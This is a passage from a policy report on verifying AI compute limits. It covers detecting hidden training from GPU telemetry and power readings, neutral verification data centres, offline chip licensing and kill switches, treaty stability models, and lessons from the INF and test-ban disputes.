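Training and inference also load a chip differently. In inference, data only runs forwards through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to correct each weight, and then an update, which changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one. A classifier, a program that learns to sort recordings into types, can look for traces of these extra stages.

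Researchers published four tests of this idea between June and November 2026. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of the GPU's own measurements once a second, including power use, temperature and memory use (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around a GPU's power cables and took ten million readings a second (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Kimpson used a similar probe for hours at a time, but trained a detector only on permitted work so that it would flag anything else (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a single power meter for a whole data centre (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026).

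| Test | Sample | Main result | Result under the hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.1% of permitted work wrongly flagged | 43–87% of training detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings, five seconds each, from one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
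| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | All 188 hidden training episodes detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power readings only | At least 96% of runs detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | As few as 27% detected in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day |

Even an error rate of 3.1 per cent would produce almost 90 false alarms per GPU per day if a monitor judged every GPU once every 30 seconds, so the monitor would have to combine many readings before raising an alarm.

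Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. In the last round, the attacker knew exactly how the classifier worked and could, for example, run a copy of it and pause the training whenever the copy rated training as more than 30 per cent likely. Such tactics evaded the previous version up to 94 per cent of the time. The improved classifier always recognised tactics it had already seen, but it detected only 43 to 87 per cent of new ones. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, with at least 99.6 per cent detected. This is encouraging because a large forbidden run needs many GPUs, but the test used no more than eight at once.

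The most effective disguise in both this test and Gargiulo and Kulp's was diluted LoRA. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adjusts an existing model by training a small set of extra numbers, and dilution mixes short bursts of this training with ordinary inference. This disguise is a bigger problem for a ban on further training of existing models than for a ban on building large new ones. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection to at least 98 per cent by adding a rule that flags the brief dip in power when the weights change. But they wrote the rule after studying this disguise, so the lower range of 48 to 88 per cent is a better guide to how well the classifier would detect a new one.

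The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. To fool the simulated data-centre meter, the operator had to vary the amount of work greatly from one training step to the next, and in small experiments this took 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same quality. A company would probably find that unacceptable, but a state with idle chips and a strong reason to cheat might accept it.

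Kimpson's approach avoids having to predict every disguise, but it depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. The operator could secretly train a model while the verifier was making that recording. About 90 seconds of training added to roughly half an hour of recordings made the detector miss one type of hidden training completely, without causing any false alarms on permitted work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and occasionally test the detector with hidden training of their own. The recording also has to cover several days, because a detector based on a single session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days.

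It is also doubtful whether a classifier that works in one laboratory will work elsewhere. Kimpson applied two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published to new recordings from the same type of GPU. One mistook every recording of a model reading users' prompts for training. The other classified most of those recordings correctly but entirely missed a run in which training and inference shared the GPU. Kimpson's model ran on one GPU and had only 168 million weights, less than 1/2,000 as many as the 400-billion-weight example.

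The methods differ greatly in what they need from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relies on measurements that the operator's own software could forge. They say that to use it against a data centre's owner, the chip would need tamper-proof sensor readings, signed reports that cannot be replayed, and proof that the monitoring program is the approved one. An electrical current probe needs none of this, but a site with 100,000 GPUs would need very many probes, and somebody would have to guard them.

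A meter for the whole site is much easier to install. It can detect large-scale training because thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging messages about once a second. Total consumption alone reveals much less. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the demand of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, which isn't even enough to distinguish an AI site from other large users of electricity.

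### A data centre that both sides trust

Re-running records and testing secret models both require somewhere to do it. The verifier's own computers would expose the host's secrets, and the host could rig its own. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard. A check would go as follows:

1. While the host's site is working, its hardware or network devices produce commitments, which go to the verifier.
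2. The verifier chooses some of them, and the host sends the matching files to the neutral centre in encrypted form.
3. The centre decrypts the files and computes their hashes again to confirm that they are the originals.
4. It re-runs the job or applies the verifier's tests, whose contents the verifier can keep secret so that the host cannot prepare for them.
5. Only an agreed result leaves the building, such as whether the job complied.

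Each side would need to be sure the other could not steal its data or rig the results. Harack and colleagues would put the centre in a country not closely aligned with either, and let nothing in or out unless both agree. Both sides would inspect the hardware, monitor it continuously, and read the checking programs before they ran. Each might also insist on the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the centre without the other's consent, in case the other tried to seize it.

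If an automatic check gave an unclear answer, human assessors could examine the files inside the centre and report a single yes or no for each question. A person's memory cannot be wiped like a computer's, so the assessors might have to accept restrictions on their later work. In extreme cases they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues admit would be unworkable in most situations.

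The centre could be small because it would re-run only samples. It would need the same GPU models as the host, since different models round numbers differently. But both sides would guard the building, so neither would have to rely on attestation alone to know what those GPUs were doing.

No such centre exists. Harack and colleagues think construction could start at once, but they describe the main obstacles as security problems with no publicly known robust solution. They also say no civilian AI data centre is currently thought to be able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking skills. A centre holding both sides' secrets would be an obvious target. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and several of the methods described here depend on it.

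### A cluster that secretly trains for a tenth of its time

Suppose the host has declared site A's 10,000 H100s for inference only, but the chips spend 10 per cent of their time on training. At the speed assumed earlier, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden training in a year, more than the illustrative cap of 10²⁵. The host could switch every chip to training for 2.4 hours each night or mix a little training into each chip's work all day.

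| Method | All chips train for 2.4 hours a night | Training mixed into inference all day |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation at start-up | Misses it if the host restores the approved program before the next check | Misses it if the approved program hides a training routine |
| Attestation of the current program at random times | Notices it: 29 checks have a 95% chance of hitting a training period | Misses it if the approved program hides a training routine |
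| Re-running the host's records | Misses it, because the declared answers are genuine | Misses it for the same reason |
| Snapshots of weights by the chip | Could notice it, but nobody has built the firmware | Could notice it, but nobody has built the firmware |
| Hashing traffic at the site's edge | Misses the training, but may notice the model leaving | Misses the training, but may notice the model leaving |
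| Total energy use | Cannot rule it out | Cannot rule it out |
| Current probe on every GPU | Should notice it | May notice it, but the share is lower than any tested |
| Power meter for the whole site | Should notice undisguised training | Doubtful |

The current probe has the best experimental support. Kimpson's detector caught hidden episodes as short as 5.1 seconds, so it should easily detect a nightly session of 2.4 hours. When training and inference ran side by side, however, Kimpson tested no training share below 25 per cent. The simulation of the whole-site meter is also a poor guide to a small, constant share of training, because it replaced the data centre's main job with training.

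Energy totals are the weakest check because the hidden share is too small for them to detect. At 40 per cent utilisation, a tenth of the chips' time amounts to only about 4 per cent of their peak capacity. The tightest limit that Kimpson and colleagues derived for A100s is 5.9 per cent of capacity, which is too loose to rule this out.

Methods that fail alone could work in combination. If the host's records account for only 90 per cent of the chips' time, the host can say that demand falls at night and the chips were idle. If the chips were in fact training a model, even a simple power meter would show that the claim was false, because an idle GPU uses far less power than one in training. The host would then have to invent a permitted job to explain the electricity, and produce records that matched the results when the job was re-run.

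An export-grade chip would provide only part of what these checks need. It already has the key and signed firmware needed for attestation, and confidential computing goes some way towards attesting the workload too. An official ordering new chips for both purposes should ask for signed sensor readings and a protected log of every program loaded after start-up, neither of which a location check requires. The re-runs, the network records and the neutral data centre all have to come from outside the chip. Ansari's survey of 20 mechanisms found that those most needed for treaty verification are also the least mature.

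### Finding out who the work was for

None of these methods shows who wanted the work done. A chip can record that the holder of a certain key submitted a job at noon, but it has no information about who owns the company that holds the key, who is paying, or who will use the results. A verifier has to get that information from customer checks, ownership records and contracts.

Banks have to establish who their customers are, and Ansari discusses similar duties for cloud companies. A provider would record a customer's identity, its key staff, the stated purpose of the work and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). Billing records would show how many chips the customer used and for how long. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but the government revoked it in January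 2025. BIS's remote-access rule now requires data centres to look into a customer's headquarters and owners.

These checks are designed to find foreign or hidden private customers. But treaty verifiers might need to know which part of a government is using the chips, for instance to keep AI out of certain military roles.

| | American cloud checks | What a treaty would need |
|---|---|---|
| Users covered | Companies that rent chips, especially foreign ones | All large users, including the host state's own ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies |
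| Control | Owners, headquarters and parent company | The public body that orders, funds or directs the work |
| Purpose | What the customer states | Evidence of the actual use and of who receives the results |
| Person checking | The cloud company, which answers to the US government | Someone the host government cannot overrule |

Ownership records are a poor guide to state control because a military laboratory has no shareholders. Suppose a defence ministry gives a university a research grant, and the university rents chips from a state-owned cloud company. The provider's records would correctly name the university as the customer. Only the grant agreement, which the government could classify, would reveal the ministry's role. If the ministry ran its own data centre, it would have no customer records.

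A customer can also divide its work among several providers so that none of them sees the total. Ansari describes a proposal for each provider to count a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the count approaches a limit, without looking at the customer's data. This works within one company. To apply it to a state, someone would have to combine the counts from every provider and know which customers were acting for the same public body.

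The greatest difficulty is that customer checks rely on a government to punish providers that lie. Under a treaty, that government may be the secret customer and could order the provider to falsify its records. The verifier would then need evidence from people. Baker and colleagues recommend interviews with staff and protected channels for whistleblowers, which need no new technology. They acknowledge that the results would depend on how many people knew about the violation, how loyal they were and how well they could lie.

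The chips could still help inspectors find inconsistencies. A treaty body could examine each large user's documents, issue the user a signing key, and require the chips to log which key authorised each job. Inspectors could compare the log with contracts and payments, and investigate any job without an approved key. But an approved hospital could lend its key to an intelligence agency, and every signature in the log would still be valid.

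## Whether the mechanism only reports or can also stop a chip

If a check revealed a violation, such as a missing server or an undeclared training run, the mechanisms described so far would leave the chips working while people decided what to do. Some designers want the chip itself to slow down or stop. That would make smuggled chips less valuable, but it would also give someone power over other people's computers. The table lists the options from least to most intrusive.

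| Option | What happens to the chip | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | It works normally, whatever it reports | People, after reading the report |
| Refuse to attest | It computes normally but stops signing statements about itself | Anyone who relies on those statements |
| Usage licence | It slows down or stops when its allowance runs out | Whoever signs the licences |
| Shut-off on command | It stops when it receives a signed order | Whoever holds the shut-off key |
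| Automatic rules | It blocks any job that breaks an agreed rule | The parties that approved the rules in advance |

Withholding attestation can harm a chip's owner more than it seems to, because cloud customers might not send data to a chip that cannot prove what software it runs. Automatic rules are the most intrusive option because the chip has to examine every job. But a rival state would probably fear a shut-off command more, since whoever holds the key can choose whose chips to stop and when, while a rule applies to every owner alike.

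### How offline licensing works

Offline licensing is the most fully worked-out way of stopping a chip. A usage licence is a signed permission that the chip must hold to keep working at full speed, and "offline" means that the owner can load it without connecting the chip to the regulator. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, described a version that a firmware update could deliver:

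1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identification number. If the owner may use the chip, the regulator signs a licence containing that number, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work).
2. When the chip starts, it checks the licence. The signature must match the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware. The identification number must be the chip's own, and the serial number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
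3. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts until the owner loads another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.8 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last about six days, after which the chip would stop computing entirely. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a milder version, in which an unlicensed chip keeps working at reduced speed or loses only one ability, such as fast transfers to memory.

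The H100 already has most of the parts needed to enforce a licence, including signed firmware, a block on older firmware releases and some memory that its owner cannot easily rewrite. Petrie estimated that engineers could develop a reasonably robust version in six months. This would be easier than Nvidia's 2021 restriction on cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards, because a licence does not have to distinguish one kind of work from another.

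It is less clear whether the H100 has enough secure memory to record used licences. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits may be free. If each licence permanently used up one bit, a chip with 100 free bits and a five-year life would need licences lasting 18 days on average, and one with ten would need licences lasting six months. Restarts use up licences faster, because a chip without suitable memory loses the rest of its allowance whenever it is switched off.

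The design also needs a way for the chip to prove that it has used its old licences. Otherwise, an owner could save up licences and keep running the chip for months after the regulator stopped issuing them. A second meter would help expose tampering with the first, but a firmware update cannot protect either meter from an attacker with a laboratory.

### What stopping chips would add to export enforcement

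A location check can expose a smuggled chip, but the chip still works. Licensing, which would stop the chip when its licence expired, would reduce what a buyer is willing to pay. Suppose a $30,000 chip normally works for five years and a smuggler delivers one with 90 days left on its licence. The buyer gets 5 per cent of the chip's working life, worth about $1,500, which is less than the smuggler paid.

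Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) similarly argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* for chips that switch themselves off or limit their functions in an unauthorised area. They expect these features to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, but do not offer them as a replacement for export controls.

Licensing could also stop violations that a location check misses. If BIS discovered that a Malaysian data centre was illegally renting computing power to a Chinese company, it could stop renewing the licences, even though every chip was where it should be. But a front company that deceived BIS about its customers would keep receiving licences until BIS found out.

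Licensing would also do little about chips that smugglers have already delivered. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of future purchases or of the warranty, but a buyer in Shenzhen with a smuggled H100 has no warranty to lose and good reason to refuse the update. The benefits would therefore come mainly from chips that leave the factory with the licensing firmware installed.

### Stolen keys, outages and lost sales

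The main security objection is that someone could steal the keys. A thief with the regulator's licensing key could license every smuggled chip, which would defeat the system but leave honest owners unharmed. A stolen shut-off key would be much more dangerous, because the thief could stop chips that hospitals or power companies depended on. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that people could die if those systems had no backup. Petrie would reduce the risk from a stolen licensing key by requiring several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, to sign each licence. The same requirement could protect shut-off commands.

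Chips could also stop without an attack. If a budget dispute closed the regulator's office for a month, honest owners might run out of licences. Large training runs are especially vulnerable because their chips have to work together. If a fault wrongly stopped each chip once every 50 years, a run on 16,000 chips would have 320 false stops a year, almost one a day, and each could hold up all the other chips.

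Nvidia publicly rejects kill switches, comparing them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It notes that its GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. These examples count for less against the Chip Security Act, because Huizenga's amendment would require mechanisms only in chips designed or marketed for AI data centres. Nvidia's broader concern about a single point of failure is still sound, since hospitals and airports also use services that run in those data centres.

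Foreign customers might also buy from someone else. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects some countries to turn to Chinese suppliers, though it doesn't estimate the lost sales. Petrie thinks manufacturers might gain, because the US government might let them sell licensed chips to customers who cannot buy any now. Those chips would appeal only to customers who would accept the US government being able to stop them in exchange for more speed than they could get from chips outside its control.

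Congress has so far avoided endorsing the idea. The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches goes back at least to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). The clause does not ban kill switches, so an exporter should not promise customers that American law rules them out. For export enforcement alone, reporting combined with slow licence expiry seems easier to defend than a shut-off command. It removes most of a smuggled chip's value without creating a key that can stop thousands of chips in a minute.

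### Verification, rulesets and discretionary enforcement

Under a treaty, a mechanism might be able to stop chips that run a state's banks, hospitals or air defences. No government is likely to depend on chips that a rival can switch off. China's reaction to the H20 chip showed that a government can fear remote shutdown even with little evidence that it is possible.

A treaty that only verifies compliance avoids this fear, but the other parties must still decide how to respond to a violation. They may be too divided to punish the violator, or may need its help on something else.

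Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, compare three ways to build an agreement on FlexHEG's secure processors.

Verification-based agreements use the secure processors only to prove what the chips have done. Owners can still run any job and can refuse to provide proof, but other states will treat a refusal as a reason to retaliate.

Under **ruleset-based agreements**, chips block forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size that has not passed a safety check. All or most of the parties must sign any change to the rules, so a state cannot abandon the agreement suddenly, although it could leave gradually by making chips without the secure processor. The rules are hard to write because a chip can count operations but cannot detect whether someone looking for flaws in a computer system wants to repair them or exploit them.

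**Discretionary enforcement** lets one or more authorities restrict particular owners' chips, for example by withholding licences. Aarne and Petrie treat it as a supplement to the other two. It could help when a state says it has lost chips, because the authorities could let those chips' licences lapse. A state that had really lost them would have no reason to object.

### Whether a state would keep to the agreement

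Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would do better by cheating. It has two rival states and gives each a value of 1 for keeping the agreement. Cheating restarts a race to build the most powerful AI, and a state gains nothing if it loses that race or if the race ends in catastrophe. Neither state gains by cheating first as long as

U × (1 − p) × q < 1

where U is the value of winning the race, p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. If U is 1.5 and p is 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as q is below 74 per cent. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit drops to 56 per cent, hardly better than a coin toss. A higher risk of catastrophe, of about a third, would bring it back to around 75 per cent.

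Aarne and Petrie expect agreements based on verification to be more stable in most cases than those based on a ruleset. Under verification, a state that discovers the other cheating can use its own unrestricted chips at once, so the cheater gains only a short lead. Under a ruleset, a state that had secretly disabled the restrictions on its own chips could gain a larger lead while its rival's chips still obeyed the rules. It could also block any change to those rules by withholding its signature.

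Rulesets are better than verification if even a brief violation could be decisive. A verification-based agreement leaves both sides with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so its collapse could start a very fast race. Aarne and Petrie did not think in 2025 that a state could gain a decisive lead within hours, but a treaty should not depend on that remaining true indefinitely.

The model's numbers are less reliable than its logic. Aarne and Petrie base the 10 per cent risk partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Governments may think the risk is much lower. The model also assumes that defeat by a rival is as bad as catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit can make cheating look less tempting than it is. Finally, it compares cheating with an agreement that the other side is certain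 to keep, but in a crisis neither side can be sure the other will keep it.

### A crisis between two states

Suppose states A and B each have 100,000 chips, and each holds a key that can shut off the other's chips. Then 2,000 of B's chips stop responding to location checks. B blames a network fault, but A suspects that B has moved them to a secret site.

Suppose A and B can each shut off the other's chips. If A shut off B's, B would retaliate, so A has a reason to disconnect its own data centres from outside networks first, so that B's command cannot reach them. B may notice the disconnection and conclude that A is about to strike. This gives B a reason to strike first, even if a genuine fault caused the disconnection.

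A simple calculation shows how much suspicion this takes. Let peace be worth 1 to A, striking first s, and being struck first l. If A thinks that B will strike with probability x, then waiting is worth (1 − x) + x × l. Striking first is worth more if

x > (1 − s) / (1 − l)

Suppose that s is 0.7, because A keeps its chips but loses the agreement, and that l is 0.2. A then does better by striking first if it thinks x, the chance that B will attack, is above 37.5 per cent. B can make the same calculation, and each side's preparations raise the other's estimate of x. These values are invented, but the danger exists whenever striking first is much better than being struck.

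**Dual authorisation** would require both states to sign a shut-off command. Neither could then shut off the other's chips alone, so neither would need to rush to do it first. But if B were cheating, it would never sign an order to stop its own chips, so the command would be useless against it. A neutral third party could break the deadlock if any two of the three signatures were enough. A would have to persuade the third party that B had cheated, and B would have to trust the third party not to side with A.

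**Slow expiry** would replace the command with licences that both states must renew, perhaps every 90 days. If A refused to sign for B's chips, B could refuse to sign for A's on the same day, and both sets of licences would expire together. Disconnecting the data centres would not keep the chips running, because a chip stops without a new licence. If slow expiry lowered s to 0.35 and raised l to 0.3, A would have to be 93 per cent sure of an attack before acting first made sense. Both sides would also have up to 90 days to send inspectors and look for the missing chips.

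The states' licences have to expire on the same date, since a state whose licences expired in a week would be vulnerable to one whose licences had two months left. The licences would also have to expire on a calendar date, however little the chips are used. Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, so a state could leave some chips switched off and save their allowances for a crisis. Preventing this would require a secure clock that keeps time without the owner's help.

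Licences that expire slowly leave time for a large violation. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some thirty times the illustrative cap of 10²⁵. Refusing to renew B's licences could therefore punish B for a forbidden training run but would probably not stop one in progress. The arrangement also fails if A has secretly unlocked its own chips, because A could then refuse to renew B's licences and lose nothing.

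Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar problem with rulesets that expire after about three months. They suggest requiring every approving state to sign a new ruleset but letting a majority extend the old one, so that one state cannot stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If there are only two states, a majority means both, so either could still block the extension, and if there are three, any two could still threaten the third.

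They also suggest that chips accept an operating licence signed by any one of several major states. This protects those states well, because each can license its own chips, but it also means the mechanism could never stop the chips of a major state that cheated. They also propose letting a chip whose licence has expired continue with a limited set of harmless jobs, such as running approved models. This might keep a hospital's service running through a crisis, although they expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions.

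For most treaties between rivals, reporting alone is the safer starting point. If the parties also want some enforcement, they could at first limit it to chips the owner has already declared lost. In the example, B could agree to let the licences of the 2,000 missing chips lapse, and would lose nothing by this if it was telling the truth.

### Tests for a report-only feature

A state that accepts reporting will want proof that nobody can add a shut-off later. The CAIS Action Fund argues that software for ping-based checks could not alter a chip's performance. That may be true of the software as first installed, but Petrie's design suggests that an update could turn an H100 into a chip that needs a licence. Inspecting today's code is therefore not enough. A designer could apply these six tests, with engineers from both sides watching:

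1. **Hostile update.** Give the manufacturer's own engineers the real signing keys and ask them to write an update that slows or stops a test chip. The feature passes only if they fail.
2. **Wiring.** Trace every connection from the reporting circuit. It may read sensors and send messages, but no connection should let it change the chip's power, clock, memory or start-up.
3. **Silence.** Switch off the reporting circuit, send it false data and revoke its certificates. The chip should run the same job at the same speed throughout.
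4. **Refused updates.** Move the chip's clock forward several years without installing anything. The chip should still start and work normally.
5. **Stolen keys.** List every key whose signature the chip accepts and assume that an enemy has them all. The worst result should be false reports or no reports.
6. **Surrounding software.** Repeat the silence test with the usual driver and data-centre software, in case one of them blocks jobs when an attestation fails.

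An H100 with a location check in its ordinary firmware would very probably fail the hostile-update and stolen-keys tests. Moving the check to a separate circuit that cannot control the GPU would solve only part of the problem, because Nvidia could still put a shut-off in the GPU's main firmware. The host state would need a veto over that firmware too, through either joint signing or a right to refuse updates.

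Aarne and Petrie point out that if owners can refuse updates, nobody can force new restrictions on them later. But owners could also refuse to repair a security flaw, and a state that wanted to falsify its reports might prefer to keep the flaw. The treaty could let the host refuse an update if it accepts more inspections until the two sides agree on a repair.

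## Turning a reading into evidence that other states accept

Suppose 400 registered chips at a data centre in Johor stop responding to location checks. BIS would treat this as a lead, which is what CSET expects location checks to produce. An official can call the owner, go through the shipping records and, if Malaysia agrees, send someone to look. If the owner's explanation is poor, BIS can refuse the next licence without proving that anyone broke the law. A prosecution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but most of that proof would come from emails, bank transfers and witnesses. In the Supermicro case, the film of two brokers using a hair dryer to move stickers is far better evidence than a missed ping would have been. One government makes all of these decisions under its own law, and its own courts hear any challenge.

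Suppose the 400 chips stop reporting from a declared facility in state B, and state A notices. A cannot prosecute B. If A wants other countries to stop selling chips to B, it has to convince B's partners, who would prefer not to believe it, and undecided states, which may think A is looking for an excuse to leave the treaty. A's own public also has to accept the consequences of sanctions or a new race. These audiences have no reason to take A's word for what a reading means.

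### What one alarm is worth

They would first need to know how often the alarm is wrong. Suppose that 1 site in 1,000 is cheating, and that a test catches 90 per cent of cheats but also flags 1 per cent of honest sites. Among 10,000 sites there are 10 cheats, and the test flags 9 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 honest sites. Of the 109 alarms, only 9 are real, so an alarm means about an 8 per cent chance of cheating. In general,

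P = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of sites that cheat, s is the share of cheats that the test catches, f is the share of honest sites that it flags, and P is the chance that a flagged site is cheating.

An 8 per cent chance that a site is cheating is a good reason to inspect it. By visiting the 109 sites that set off alarms, inspectors could find nine of the ten cheats. But a government that made a public accusation after every alarm would be wrong about eleven times in twelve.

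The result also depends on what people believed beforehand. Whoever is judging, each alarm from this test multiplies the odds of cheating by 90 (0.9 divided by 0.01), but a rival and a partner start from very different odds. The starting beliefs in this table are invented.

| Who is judging | Chance of cheating before any alarm | After one alarm | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A suspicious rival | 1 in 10 | 91% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
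| An undecided state | 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 89% | 99.9% |
| A partner of the accused | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 45% | 99% |

After one alarm, the rival is nearly certain and the partner is unconvinced, though both have calculated correctly. After three, they almost agree, but only if the alarms are independent. If a faulty network switch disconnected the 400 chips, both the location check and the daily attestation would fail, and the second failure would add no evidence. The follow-up should therefore be a check that could go wrong only for different reasons, such as a physical count or an interview with staff.

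A single test could persuade the undecided state if it were accurate enough. For an alarm to mean a 95 per cent chance of cheating, the test could flag no more than about one honest site in 21,000. Showing that level of accuracy would take about 63,000 trials on honest sites with no false alarms.

No detector of forbidden training has a record like that. In April 2026 Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Later studies give such rates, but from small numbers of GPUs or from simulations. Ansari also cites classifiers that were right 95 per cent of the time in tests where nobody was trying to fool them. Export pings could supply false-alarm rates for location checks, but only if BIS recorded how each alarm turned out.

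### Authentication and certification

A low error rate is of little use if other states suspect the device. Arms-control engineers distinguish between authentication, which satisfies the inspecting side that a device's readings are accurate, and certification, which satisfies the host that the device is safe to have on site and reveals no secrets beyond what was agreed. Marleau (2015), *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, explained the distinction at a joint meeting of American and Chinese experts in Beijing. The two aims conflict because an inspector would like to see all the data and a host would like to reveal almost none.

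*Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) divides authentication into two parts. The inspector needs assurance, first, that the equipment reports accurately and, second, that the data came from that equipment within the right period and that nobody changed it afterwards. When an Nvidia chip signs a fresh random number, the signature gives good assurance on the second point, provided that nobody has copied the chip's key. It gives none on the first, because a chip whose firmware under-reported its work would sign the false total too.

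How much each government could trust a report signed with Nvidia's keys depends on where the chip is.

| Chip's location | Authentication by the inspecting side | Certification by the host |
|---|---|---|
| China, with American inspectors | The United States can question Nvidia, but the operator has had the chip for years | China cannot read most of the firmware, so it cannot rule out hidden messages |
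| United States, with Chinese inspectors | China has to trust a company that Washington can give orders to | The United States can question Nvidia and demand its records |

A 2001 IAEA draft, reproduced by the American government laboratory PNNL, described authentication as getting genuine information from equipment over which the agency "lacks sufficient control or knowledge". The chip in the second case fits that description. An undecided state also lacks sufficient control or knowledge, wherever the chip is. Such a state might still give some weight to an Nvidia-signed report of a violation in the United States, since neither Nvidia nor Washington would have much reason to invent one. The same report about a Chinese site would carry less weight, because Washington might want it to be true.

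*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, by the Los Alamos engineers MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, describes how both sides of a weapons inspection could trust the same instrument. The early steps assure the host about whichever unit the parties eventually use. The two sides then test the selected unit together before the inspectors take it on their visit.

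The procedure is hard to transfer to chips because inspectors measure a warhead with a separate instrument, whereas a chip that reports on itself is both the instrument and the object under inspection. There may also be 100,000 chips to inspect. The parties could pick chips at random, run jobs of known size on them and see whether the reports were right. This would expose careless falsification, but a chip whose backdoor waited for a secret command would pass. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that several states would have to audit the hardware and software to be confident that there were no backdoors. For the most advanced chips, Harack and colleagues think this would mean observing the companies that design and make them, which guard their methods closely.

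### The 9M729 missile and evidence that stays secret

Governments have often had to accuse one another on evidence they did not want to show. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, but a party could test a missile beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher if it meant to base that missile on ships or aircraft. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation* describes how Russia used this exception. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each flight could pass as lawful, so only someone who knew that both involved the same missile could see the violation.

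The United States gave Russia the missile's test history, the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia denied everything and, Coats says, kept asking for details that would show how the Americans had found out. It did not admit the missile existed until Washington published the missile's Russian designation in late 2017. It then said the missile's longest flight had covered less than 480 km. The treaty's forum for such disputes met in 2016 and 2017 without settling anything.

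In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés. American and NATO officials stayed away, on the grounds that a static display could not show the missile's range. An accused state needs a way to answer the accusation, but both sides have to agree beforehand on what evidence would be sufficient.

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, but its allies took more than four years to endorse the charge. The timeline in NATO's *The INF Treaty* (2019) shows that they said in July 2018 that Russia "appears" to be in violation, and did not back the American finding until that December. Even then, allies led by Germany pressed for one last attempt at diplomacy, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018). The treaty lapsed in August 2019.

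Chip readings have one advantage over this kind of evidence, because a government can publish a timed reply without exposing a spy or a satellite. In other ways, limits on AI training would be harder to enforce than limits on missiles. Radars and satellites can follow a missile from outside the country that launched it, but a training run takes place inside a building. A four-year dispute would also be far too slow for a model that 100,000 H100s might train in days. And while Russia could have destroyed its missiles, as Washington demanded, a state could hand over a forbidden model and keep a copy.

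### Shared data on a tremor in China

The test-ban treaty addresses the problem of secret evidence by giving its members the same raw data. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has 307 certified facilities around the world, including seismic stations. The CTBTO (2026) reports that its network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

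On 6 February 2026 an American official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. In October 2025 President Trump had announced a return to testing, so undecided states had reason to take China's reply seriously.

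The CTBTO responded the same day, saying its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). Eleven days later, the CTBTO (2026) added that it had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question. Both were far below 500 tonnes of TNT, and the data could not establish their cause with confidence. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) explains that the readings came from a station in Kazakhstan in the CTBTO's own network. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a signal. Its shape was consistent with an explosion, but an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

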